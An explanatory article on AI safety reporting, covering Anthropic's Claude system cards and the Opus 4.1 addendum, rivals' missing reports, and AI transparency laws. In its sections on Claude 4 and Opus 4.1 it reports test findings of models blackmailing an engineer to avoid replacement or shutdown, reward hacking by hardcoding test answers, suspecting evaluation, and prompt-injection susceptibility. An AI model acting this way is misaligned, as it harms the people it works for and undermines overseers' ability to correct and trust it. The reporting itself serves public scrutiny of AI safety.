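# Anthropic's system cards for incremental Claude releases

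## Safety reports for AI models up to July 2025: Anthropic's first cards and its rivals' missing ones

A system card is a public report in which the developer of an AI model describes the safety tests it ran, the results, and the safeguards it applied. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes system cards for its major releases. It also reports on small upgrades, including some that its own safety policy did not require it to test again. Its competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI have published reports less regularly. In the first seven months of 2025, each released a prominent model with no report or with one that arrived weeks late.

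Some companies prefer the older term "model card". Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2019 as short records of a model's intended uses and of how well it performs for different groups of people. The documents have since grown, and a card for a large language model now usually covers scores on standard tests, refusals of harmful requests, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. For the most capable models it also covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) lists researchers, experts and policymakers as the readers. Businesses can also use the cards when deciding whether to move their products to a new model.

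An addendum is a shorter report that supplements an earlier system card and covers mainly what changed. It saves the developer work, but readers need both documents and have to trust that earlier results still hold for the new model wherever the developer did not repeat the tests. Developers tend to use addenda for incremental releases, which are upgrades or smaller models that do not clearly exceed the developer's most capable earlier model.

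No US law in this period obliged a developer to publish either kind of document. What existed was a set of promises.

### The 2023 White House commitment

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with President Joe Biden's administration on the voluntary commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under the sixth commitment, companies would publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope." Each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing those details would be irresponsible.

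A company therefore had to report on a release only if it met two conditions. The release had to be "significant", which the text does not define, and the model had to be "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. (A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable of its time, though companies and laws define the term differently.) The second condition alone excludes most small upgrades, since an improved version of a company's second-best model does not surpass the industry frontier. A company that advanced the frontier in many small steps could also claim that no single step was significant.

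The text also did not say who would decide. "Overall more powerful" has no agreed measure, since one model may be better than another at writing code but worse at mathematics. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis from the AI policy research center GovAI, warned that the commitments left many details open and that their force without legislation was unclear.

Later promises were somewhat broader. In October 2023, Google and other companies accepted a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, developers including Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the Seoul signatories promised to disclose their models' capabilities and limitations, to be open about risk assessments, and to explain how, "if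 at all", outsiders such as governments took part in those assessments. They could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

### Anthropic's documents from Claude 3 to Claude 4

Anthropic published its model card for the Claude 3 family in March 2024, together with the models. From largest to smallest, these were Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Besides benchmark scores, the card reported results from tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The tests covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic placed the family at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the policy's level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet add much to what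 a search engine offers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June 2024. Anthropic wrote an addendum for it rather than a new card, which it considered unnecessary because the model was an evolution of the Claude 3 family. That reason is about lineage, and it fits a little awkwardly with the results in the same document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Claude 3 Opus, until then the company's best model, so by the definition above it was hardly an incremental release.

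The RSP then required a full round of evaluations when a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, had grown fourfold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached that threshold, but Anthropic tested it for catastrophic risks anyway and summarized the results in the addendum. Anthropic explained that regular tests before release were worthwhile even when the policy did not require them, partly because the science of such tests was immature and the company needed the practice. It kept the model at ASL-2.

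A second addendum, in October 2024, covered the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept its old name. Although the name suggested a minor release, the upgraded Sonnet brought a new kind of risk because it could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. The US and British government AI safety institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before release. Haiku, a small, cheap model well short of the company's best, is the better example of an incremental release, and Anthropic still covered it in a public report.

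In February 2025 Anthropic returned to publishing a full document, now called a "system card", for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model was a substantial advance despite its modest version number. It was the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering, and it led Anthropic's range. Anthropic ran its full catastrophic-risk evaluations on it, concluded that ASL-2 still applied, and warned that its next model might well need stricter safeguards. It also reported that the model's visible reasoning often failed to mention what had influenced its answer, and that the model sometimes wrote code to pass a particular test without solving the underlying problem. These findings are useful to outsiders, but the card is weak evidence of whether Anthropic reports on small releases, because any developer that took the 2023 commitment seriously would have published a report on such a significant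 model.

The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 pages. Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. Sonnet 4, the less capable model, stayed at ASL-2. The card also described an experiment in which Opus 4, playing an office assistant about to be replaced, frequently tried to blackmail the engineer responsible.

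By the summer of 2025, the main evidence that Anthropic issued safety reports for small releases was its two addenda from 2024, especially the second. A clearer example did not come until August 2025, with the addendum for Claude Opus 4.1.

### GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's defense

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on April 14, 2025. The models were at first available only through OpenAI's programming interface, not in ChatGPT, and they scored higher on coding tests than the earlier GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). OpenAI published no system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get one.

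The company gave several grounds for this over the following month. One was relative capability. As Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported, OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and for those two it did publish a safety report. (It released them two days after GPT-4.1, so on April 14 the stronger models were not yet public.)

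OpenAI also gave policy grounds. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson explained the company's rules by citing the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. The framework, which OpenAI had revised that month, concentrates on severe harms and on deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 OpenAI post on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That phrase comes from the scope clause of the White House commitments, which OpenAI had published on its own site in *Moving AI governance forward*.

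Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, made the fullest technical argument in May, when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT. He wrote that the model built on the safety work for GPT-4o and performed about as well as GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard safety evaluations. He argued that the safety questions GPT-4.1 raised, though substantial, were different from those of a frontier model, because it added no new modality, such as sound or video, and no new way of interacting with the model, and was not more intelligent than o3. That month OpenAI also opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' scores on tests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), false statements, and following the right instructions when instructions conflict. OpenAI said it would keep the page up to date.

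OpenAI has the better argument about the wording of the 2023 commitment, since GPT-4.1 was not more powerful overall than everything else on the market. But the commitment was a minimum, and CyberScoop observed that OpenAI had published safety reports for its earlier fine-tuned models (existing models given further training for particular purposes). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier promise. Adler granted that people could reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. Adler told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency, but that because the norms were voluntary, each company decided whether and when to publish one.

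Kahn and Nolan raised a different concern. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had shown some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. Heidecke's comparison with o3 partly answers this concern, because if a stronger model from the same company has passed the dangerous-capability tests, a weaker one will probably pass too.

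The comparison is much less useful for judging behavior. How readily a model follows malicious instructions does not depend closely on its intelligence, and fine-tuning can change it. Some evidence comes from SplxAI, a company that sells security testing of AI systems. Its researchers took the instructions they had used to turn GPT-4o into a financial-advice chatbot, including 11 security rules, and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1. CyberScoop reported that, over more than 1,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help, but writing new ones from scratch did, which took four to five hours.

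SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and its test concerned one chatbot and did not cover weapons or catastrophic harm. The results do not contradict Heidecke's claim of parity, which rested on different tests, but a business would want to know them before switching. Dominik Jurinčić, a SplxAI researcher, thought many businesses would switch, since OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to its most popular enterprise model. The Hub could give businesses some of the information they need, but it opened a month after the release, and its first categories did not include biological or cyber capabilities.

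### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card. The company announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it clearly fell within the 2023 commitment. On April 2, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

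The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller reason. She said the release was "experimental", meant to collect feedback from a limited group of people, and that the card would come with the production version. TIME later pointed out that, days before she spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google's card appeared 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long according to Fortune and eight according to TIME, and it contained little about safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager." He suggested that Google either had not finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or had finished and was holding the results until the model reached all users. On April 28, Google added a 17-page document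 with specific evaluations, in which it reported significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking.

Google told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston took this to mean that fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, might get no separate results, and objected that they can behave very differently from the original model. Critics could make the same objection to OpenAI, and an addendum is one way to answer it.

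On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust." *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with dates. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5, but it told TIME that it had given the institute access only after the release. The first request seems to me the most practical, because a company could otherwise postpone its report indefinitely by calling a model "experimental."

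### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 with no system card, and did not answer when Nolan asked whether one existed. It had never joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. The launch came one day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, for which xAI apologized.

Researchers at rival companies objected openly, which is unusual. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". *AI #125*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the posts at length. Barak complained that there was no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities, that the model gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" worsened emotional dependence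 on chatbots. He also argued that routinely testing for ordinary harms and publishing the results prepares the industry for larger harms.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems with safety evaluations too, but said they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings," Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

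Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, as Barak said at the outset. That is a reason to treat their wording with caution, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Its absence did not establish whether xAI had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations. He gave no results, so outsiders still knew little about the testing. Users also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed the behavior and said it had changed the model's instructions to stop it. The company later published its first model card, as ailabwatch noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

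### How critics treated Anthropic

Very little of the criticism in these disputes praised Anthropic by comparison. CyberScoop's article on GPT-4.1, TIME's account of the British letter and the three Fortune articles on Gemini do not mention Anthropic. Barak listed Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that at least publish a card with some evaluations, and Al-Sibai repeated the list. In the Fortune article on Grok 4, Nolan named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had improved their transparency.

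The exception is *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded the main developers. Anthropic came first, with a C+. The institute credited it with leading on risk assessments, particularly for running the only trials with human participants to measure whether a model helps people with biological threats. It also praised the company's alignment research, privacy policy and legal structure as a public benefit corporation. It did not list reports on minor upgrades among its reasons. That July, Anthropic raised the question of compulsory reporting in a proposal to lawmakers.

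## The Claude Opus 4.1 addendum of August 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. In its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1*, the company said the new model was better at coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. Anthropic kept the price the same and recommended that customers switch from Opus 4 "for all uses". It published a 22-page safety report, *System Card Addendum* (2025), the same day. The addendum is the clearest case of Anthropic testing a model and publishing the results when its own policy did not call for new tests. OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it considered too minor to need one.

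### When the policy required new tests

Version 2.2 of the RSP had taken effect on May 14. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first made a preliminary assessment, to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two things was enough to make it so: a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated finetuning and elicitation. (Elicitation means drawing more out of an existing model, for example with better prompts or software tools.)

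Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. If a better training method lets a new model do as well on the relevant tests as the old one would have done with four times the computation, effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the developer used no more chips. Anthropic called measuring effective compute an open research question. It planned to track the figure during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

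The policy used months elapsed to account for finetuning and elicitation, because Anthropic had no measure of how much they improved a model. The limit was three months until October 2024, when Anthropic doubled it to six after finding that the shorter interval pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

The two criteria could both miss a model that became much better at something dangerous after two months of finetuning. A measure taken during pretraining might not capture the change, and the six months would not be up. The policy covered such cases only by giving the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, discretion to order a comprehensive assessment anyway.

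Anthropic stated that Opus 4.1 met neither criterion. Readers can check the six-month limit against the release dates, but they can't check the compute claim because the addendum gives no figure for it. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that some threshold is necessary, because nobody wants a full round of tests for every trivial revision. He also thought it very unlikely that a small upgrade would cross another important danger level so soon after Opus 4, but he found the criteria "a little loose now that we're seeing them tested in practice."

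Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model below the threshold. The policy was less clear about whether such a model needed a card. Anthropic had promised model cards for "significant new models" as one of its basic safeguards, but neither the policy nor the 2023 White House commitment defined "significant". Mowshowitz considered the whole card optional, which is probably the better reading for a model that Anthropic called incremental, though the company was also asking every Opus 4 customer to move to it.

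### What Anthropic tested and what it skipped

Anthropic designed the tests to look for differences from Opus 4. For catastrophic risks, it used only automated tests, which are quick and easy to repeat, and gave low priority to tests on which models already scored too high for the results to be informative. Its Safeguards team, which checks how models handle harmful requests, ran a shortened set of tests in English only.

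Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the May report on Claude 4, describes two biological-risk exercises that the company did not repeat for Opus 4.1. In the first, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only basic internet resources scored 25%. In the second, biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model over three days. Anthropic also commissioned no new tests from its government partners before releasing Opus 4.1, and referred readers to the outside assessments of Opus 4.

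Skipping the human trial mattered less than it may seem, because the trial was meant to establish whether a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, and Opus 4.1 had those from the start. The remaining question was whether it came near ASL-4, the next level up, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons program or the ability to replace a junior AI researcher. In May Anthropic had also used expert red-teaming to answer that question, but in August it relied on automated scores alone.

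The addendum also has no results for several tests of everyday behavior that the Safeguards team ran in May, which covered long conversations, requests whose intent was unclear, and a standard set of jailbreaks. In other areas Anthropic ran the tests but published no numbers. It described Opus 4.1 as comparable to Opus 4 on child safety and political bias, and as very similar in its susceptibility to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page or pop-up to take control of the model. The May card reported that Opus 4 resisted 71% of these attacks without additional safeguards and 89% with them. A business whose agents read outside web pages would want the new number, since "very similar" could include a drop of several points.

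### Refusals and the behavioral audit

Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that clearly broke Anthropic's usage rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. Harmful responses therefore fell by more than half, and the margins of error do not overlap. Refusals of legitimate requests rose only from 0.05% to 0.08%, well within the margins of error, so there is little evidence for Mowshowitz's view that the improvement led to more of them.

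The improvement is visible only because Anthropic reported both models' results on the same updated English questions. Opus 4 had scored 98.43% in May on an earlier multilingual set, and a reader comparing that figure with Opus 4.1's 98.76% would have seen almost no change.

Anthropic's main check on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) used an automated auditor built on Opus 4. The auditor worked from 290 scenarios, most of them extreme. In some it sought help acquiring nuclear weapons, and in others it gave the model a chance to alter its own safeguards. It held 1,160 simulated conversations of 24 to 64 turns with each of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic then used automated scoring to rate the conversations from 1 to 10 on eight traits, including deception of the user, cooperation with misuse, and self-preservation.

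The clearest change was in cooperation with egregious misuse, where the number of conversations scoring above 5 fell by roughly 25%. Anthropic advised against relying on the absolute scores, which depend heavily on the scenarios the auditor ran, but considered comparisons between models meaningful.

Opus 4.1 seemed slightly more inclined than Opus 4 to suspect that it was being tested, which concerned Anthropic because it could make the results less valid. In a separate scenario where blackmail was a model's only means of avoiding shutdown, Opus 4.1 attempted it about as often as Opus 4, and Anthropic called both rates concerningly high. A short comparative report is useful here too, since customers can learn from it that an upgrade has not fixed a known fault. One weakness of the method is that an auditor built on Opus 4 may miss the same things that Opus 4 and its close relatives miss.

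### Reward hacking and a corrected error

Reward hacking occurs when a model uses a loophole to meet the stated requirements of a task without achieving its purpose. For example, a model asked to make a program pass a set of tests may write the expected answers directly into the code, so that the program passes the tests but is useless for anything else.

Anthropic found a slight regression in Opus 4.1 on difficult coding problems that tempt models to cheat. An automated classifier flagged 12% of its attempts, compared with 9% of Opus 4's. Hidden tests, which the models could not see while working, gave rates of 14% and 13%. Opus 4.1 did better in one of two training environments, at 10% against 15%, and the average over all the measures was the same for both models. Anthropic still warned that Opus 4.1 might be "somewhat more likely to hack in deployment settings". It gave no margins of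 error for these rates, so the three-point difference in the classifier's results could be chance. Both models did far better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the classifier had flagged 44% of the time.

The same part of the addendum corrected a mistake in the Claude 4 card. One evaluation consists of coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly because of a deliberate bug or a missing component, and the right response is to tell the user so. With minimal instructions, Opus 4.1 cheated on 52% of these tasks and Opus 4 on 51%. When the prompt told the models not to write code just to pass the tests, the rates fell to 18% and 19%. The Claude 4 card, published in May, had reported Opus 4's rate under that prompt as 5%.

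The correction also lowered Sonnet 4's rate from 10% to 7%. Anthropic had originally reported that the prompt cut Opus 4's hacking more than ninefold, and had suggested that Opus 4 might be easier than Sonnet 4 to steer away from hacking. On the corrected figures, the prompt had a larger effect on Sonnet 4, cutting its hacking about sevenfold, compared with less than threefold for Opus 4.

Anthropic announced the correction in a footnote to the addendum but did not fix the Claude 4 card until September 2, four weeks later. It then corrected the table's numbers and added a changelog entry, but left the caption uncorrected, including its claims that Opus 4 performed best and that prompting reduced its hacking "by over 9×".

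Another footnote in the addendum concerned a test of whether a model can design fragments of a dangerous virus that get past the order screening at companies that make custom DNA. The scores on two of the test's criteria had been wrong in May. Anthropic had attributed an apparent drop on one of those criteria to the way the newer models approached molecular biology. The September changelog does not list this error, and the old explanation stayed in the card.

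Anthropic did not explain how it found either mistake, but rerunning old tests on old models is a likely way to find such errors. A developer that issues no report on a small upgrade has less reason to rerun those tests.

### Dangerous capabilities

On the tests for catastrophic risks the two models were close, and Opus 4.1 was sometimes the weaker. Some of the results in the addendum were:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Threshold of concern |
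|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Cybench hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | none set |
| Speedup achieved in code that trains a language model | 2.99× | 2.84× | 4× |
| Best score on a text-based reinforcement learning task | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |

The software problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming tasks, and the scores are averages, so they are not whole numbers. Anthropic counted a Cybench challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, so solving two more of the 35 challenges is weak evidence of improvement. Mowshowitz attributed most of the differences between the models to measurement error and random variation.

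The biology results also changed little. Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 on questions about novel biological engineering and Opus 4 scored 0.47, with a margin of error of 0.09 on each. On two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.84 and 0.72, while Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and 0.67. Both models' scores on the first task were above the 80% threshold that Anthropic had set in May as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and both models already had the corresponding safeguards.

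These numbers support Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.1 was an incremental step and remained below ASL-4, but the tests could not detect risks they did not cover. In May, several of Anthropic's outside red-teamers had reported that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried before. They formed this judgment over long sessions with the model, and the automated scores in the addendum could not have replaced it.

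### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Some customers noticed a bigger change than the scores suggest. In the release announcement, Anthropic quoted Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, as saying that the improvement on its test of junior developers' work was about as large as the one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic had assessed comprehensively. An endorsement in a product announcement is weak evidence, and skill at routine programming is not one of the dangers the policy covered. But it shows how much more useful a model can become without reaching the "notably more capable" threshold.

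A more neutral measurement came from METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR added Opus 4.1 to its list on August 6, the day after the release. On the same set of tasks, METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 (uncertainty range 56 to 215) and 86 minutes for Opus 4 (44 to 144). The increase is about a third, but the ranges overlap so widely that the true difference could be zero. These estimates fit Anthropic's description of a modest upgrade, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

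Closer outside scrutiny came in the autumn. On October 26 Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model pursuing its own aims might act in ways that lead to catastrophe. The company showed METR unredacted drafts. METR (2025) published its review on October 28, twelve weeks after Opus 4.1's release, and described Anthropic as arguing that the risk from both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The review covered only sabotage. Anthropic cited no outside check of Opus 4.1 itself for the addendum's results on refusals, biology and hacking.

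## What Anthropic asked lawmakers to require, July 2025 to June 2026

On July 7, 2025, four weeks before it released Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic proposed that governments require the largest AI developers to publish system cards. It then supported a California law, SB 53, which required some safety reporting, and in June 2026 it issued a longer set of proposals. These texts differ on when an upgraded model needs a report, and under the June 2026 proposals a model like Opus 4.1 might not need one.

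### Anthropic's arguments for a legal requirement

In June 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal transparency standard in a New York Times article. He wanted Congress and the White House to write it together, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument", Quartz reported. He argued that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 against the ban.

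Amodei argued that voluntary disclosure might not last. According to AllMind AI's machine-written summary of the article, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already followed similar practices, but that companies' priorities could shift as models grew more powerful. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the July proposal, also argues that companies could not withdraw these disclosures once the law required them. In a September post endorsing SB 53, Anthropic (2025) added that labs could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Unless the law binds both, a developer that holds a model back to finish its report loses time to a rival that doesn't. The missing and late reports for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 support the claim that voluntary promises are weak, although they don't prove that competition was the cause.

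Anthropic also argued that lawmakers needed evidence before deciding on stricter rules, because people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. It said published safety plans and system cards would help provide that evidence. A legislator who doubts the danger could still accept this argument.

Anthropic argued against detailed technical rules on the grounds that evaluation methods go out of date within months. Its own work offers some support, since by August 2025 it was giving low priority to tests that its models had outgrown. In the September post it criticized SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, for "prescriptive technical mandates". But if lawmakers leave the content of a system card largely to the developer, a company that is required to publish one can still make it much less detailed than before.

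### The July 2025 proposal

Anthropic wanted the rules to apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. It suggested that lawmakers base the thresholds on a combination of measures, including computing power, performance on evaluations, revenue, and research spending, and review them periodically. It had internally discussed example cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

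Each of these developers would have to write a Secure Development Framework, a plan for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks from its models. The plan would have to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from misaligned models acting on their own. Anthropic did not include cyberattacks on this minimum list, although it already tested its models for hacking ability. The developer would have to publish the plan on its website and certify that it was following the plan. Anthropic compared the plan to its own RSP and to similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so for those companies the law would mostly have made an existing practice permanent.

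The developer would also have to publish a system card when it deployed a model. The card would summarize the tests, their results and any mitigations required, and would have to be "updated if the model is substantially revised". Anthropic did not define a substantial revision or say who would decide whether a revision qualified. The update could presumably be an addendum. Developers could redact parts of the card if publishing them would compromise public safety or the safety and security of the model.

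Finally, Anthropic wanted to make it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it was following its framework. Existing whistleblower laws could then protect an employee who exposed the lie, because the employee would be reporting a violation of law rather than just a breach of company policy. The ban would also let regulators concentrate on deliberate misconduct.

### SB 53 and the European code

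California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so an upgrade's total includes the operations used to train the model it builds on. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts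 such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

This deadline would rule out a report that arrives weeks late, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law also counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might claim this exception for an "experimental" release, but it would have trouble doing so after opening the model to hundreds of millions of people.

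The statute does not define "substantially modified". It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The developer therefore writes its own test, but the state can penalize it for not following that test, which gives the arrangement more force than a voluntary policy.

A system card satisfies the reporting duty if it contains the required information, whatever else it covers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer could therefore comply without publishing anything on political bias, prompt injection or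 cheating on coding tasks, all of which Anthropic discussed in the Opus 4.1 addendum.

Only California's attorney general can sue over violations, for at most $1 million each. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, an earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version with annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't include them. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $7 billion in October 2025, so the largest fine for a single violation would have equaled about 75 minutes of sales. The embarrassment of a lawsuit probably deters a company of that size more than the fine does.

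Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, before the final votes, but said it would prefer a federal law. It warned that the computing threshold could miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules. On December 19 it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy that could go further than the law.

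The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, has a more explicit rule for updates. Developers that follow its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model they consider capable of causing large-scale harm. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for example by a material change in its capabilities after further training. They must also generally update reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The code calls for a public summary of these reports only where one is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

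### The June 2026 framework

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that developers also submit to outside evaluation and that governments have a way to block or deter dangerous deployments. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

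The proposed rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Developers would certify each year that they were following their safety frameworks, publish a risk report covering all their public models at least every six months, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

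The framework contains two different rules on system cards. In the paragraph introducing its transparency proposals, Anthropic writes that developers should publish a card "whenever they release a covered model or add a major new capability." The detailed recommendation that follows is narrower. It would require a card only when the developer releases a model for general access and, in at least one of the four risk areas, that model either is "materially more capable than any covered model" the developer has already deployed or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability.

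Lawmakers are more likely to copy the detailed version, since Anthropic wrote it as a recommended legal provision. It would cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking, because the comparison applies to each risk area separately. But it would exempt most incremental releases, including many for which Anthropic voluntarily publishes cards.

The penalties for a missing card are also uncertain. Whatever enforcement system a government chooses, Anthropic recommends civil penalties for failing to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but this list does not include failing to publish a system card. A missing card appears as a violation only in the optional part of Anthropic's proposal, which describes how an agency might fine developers or stop them from deploying further models.

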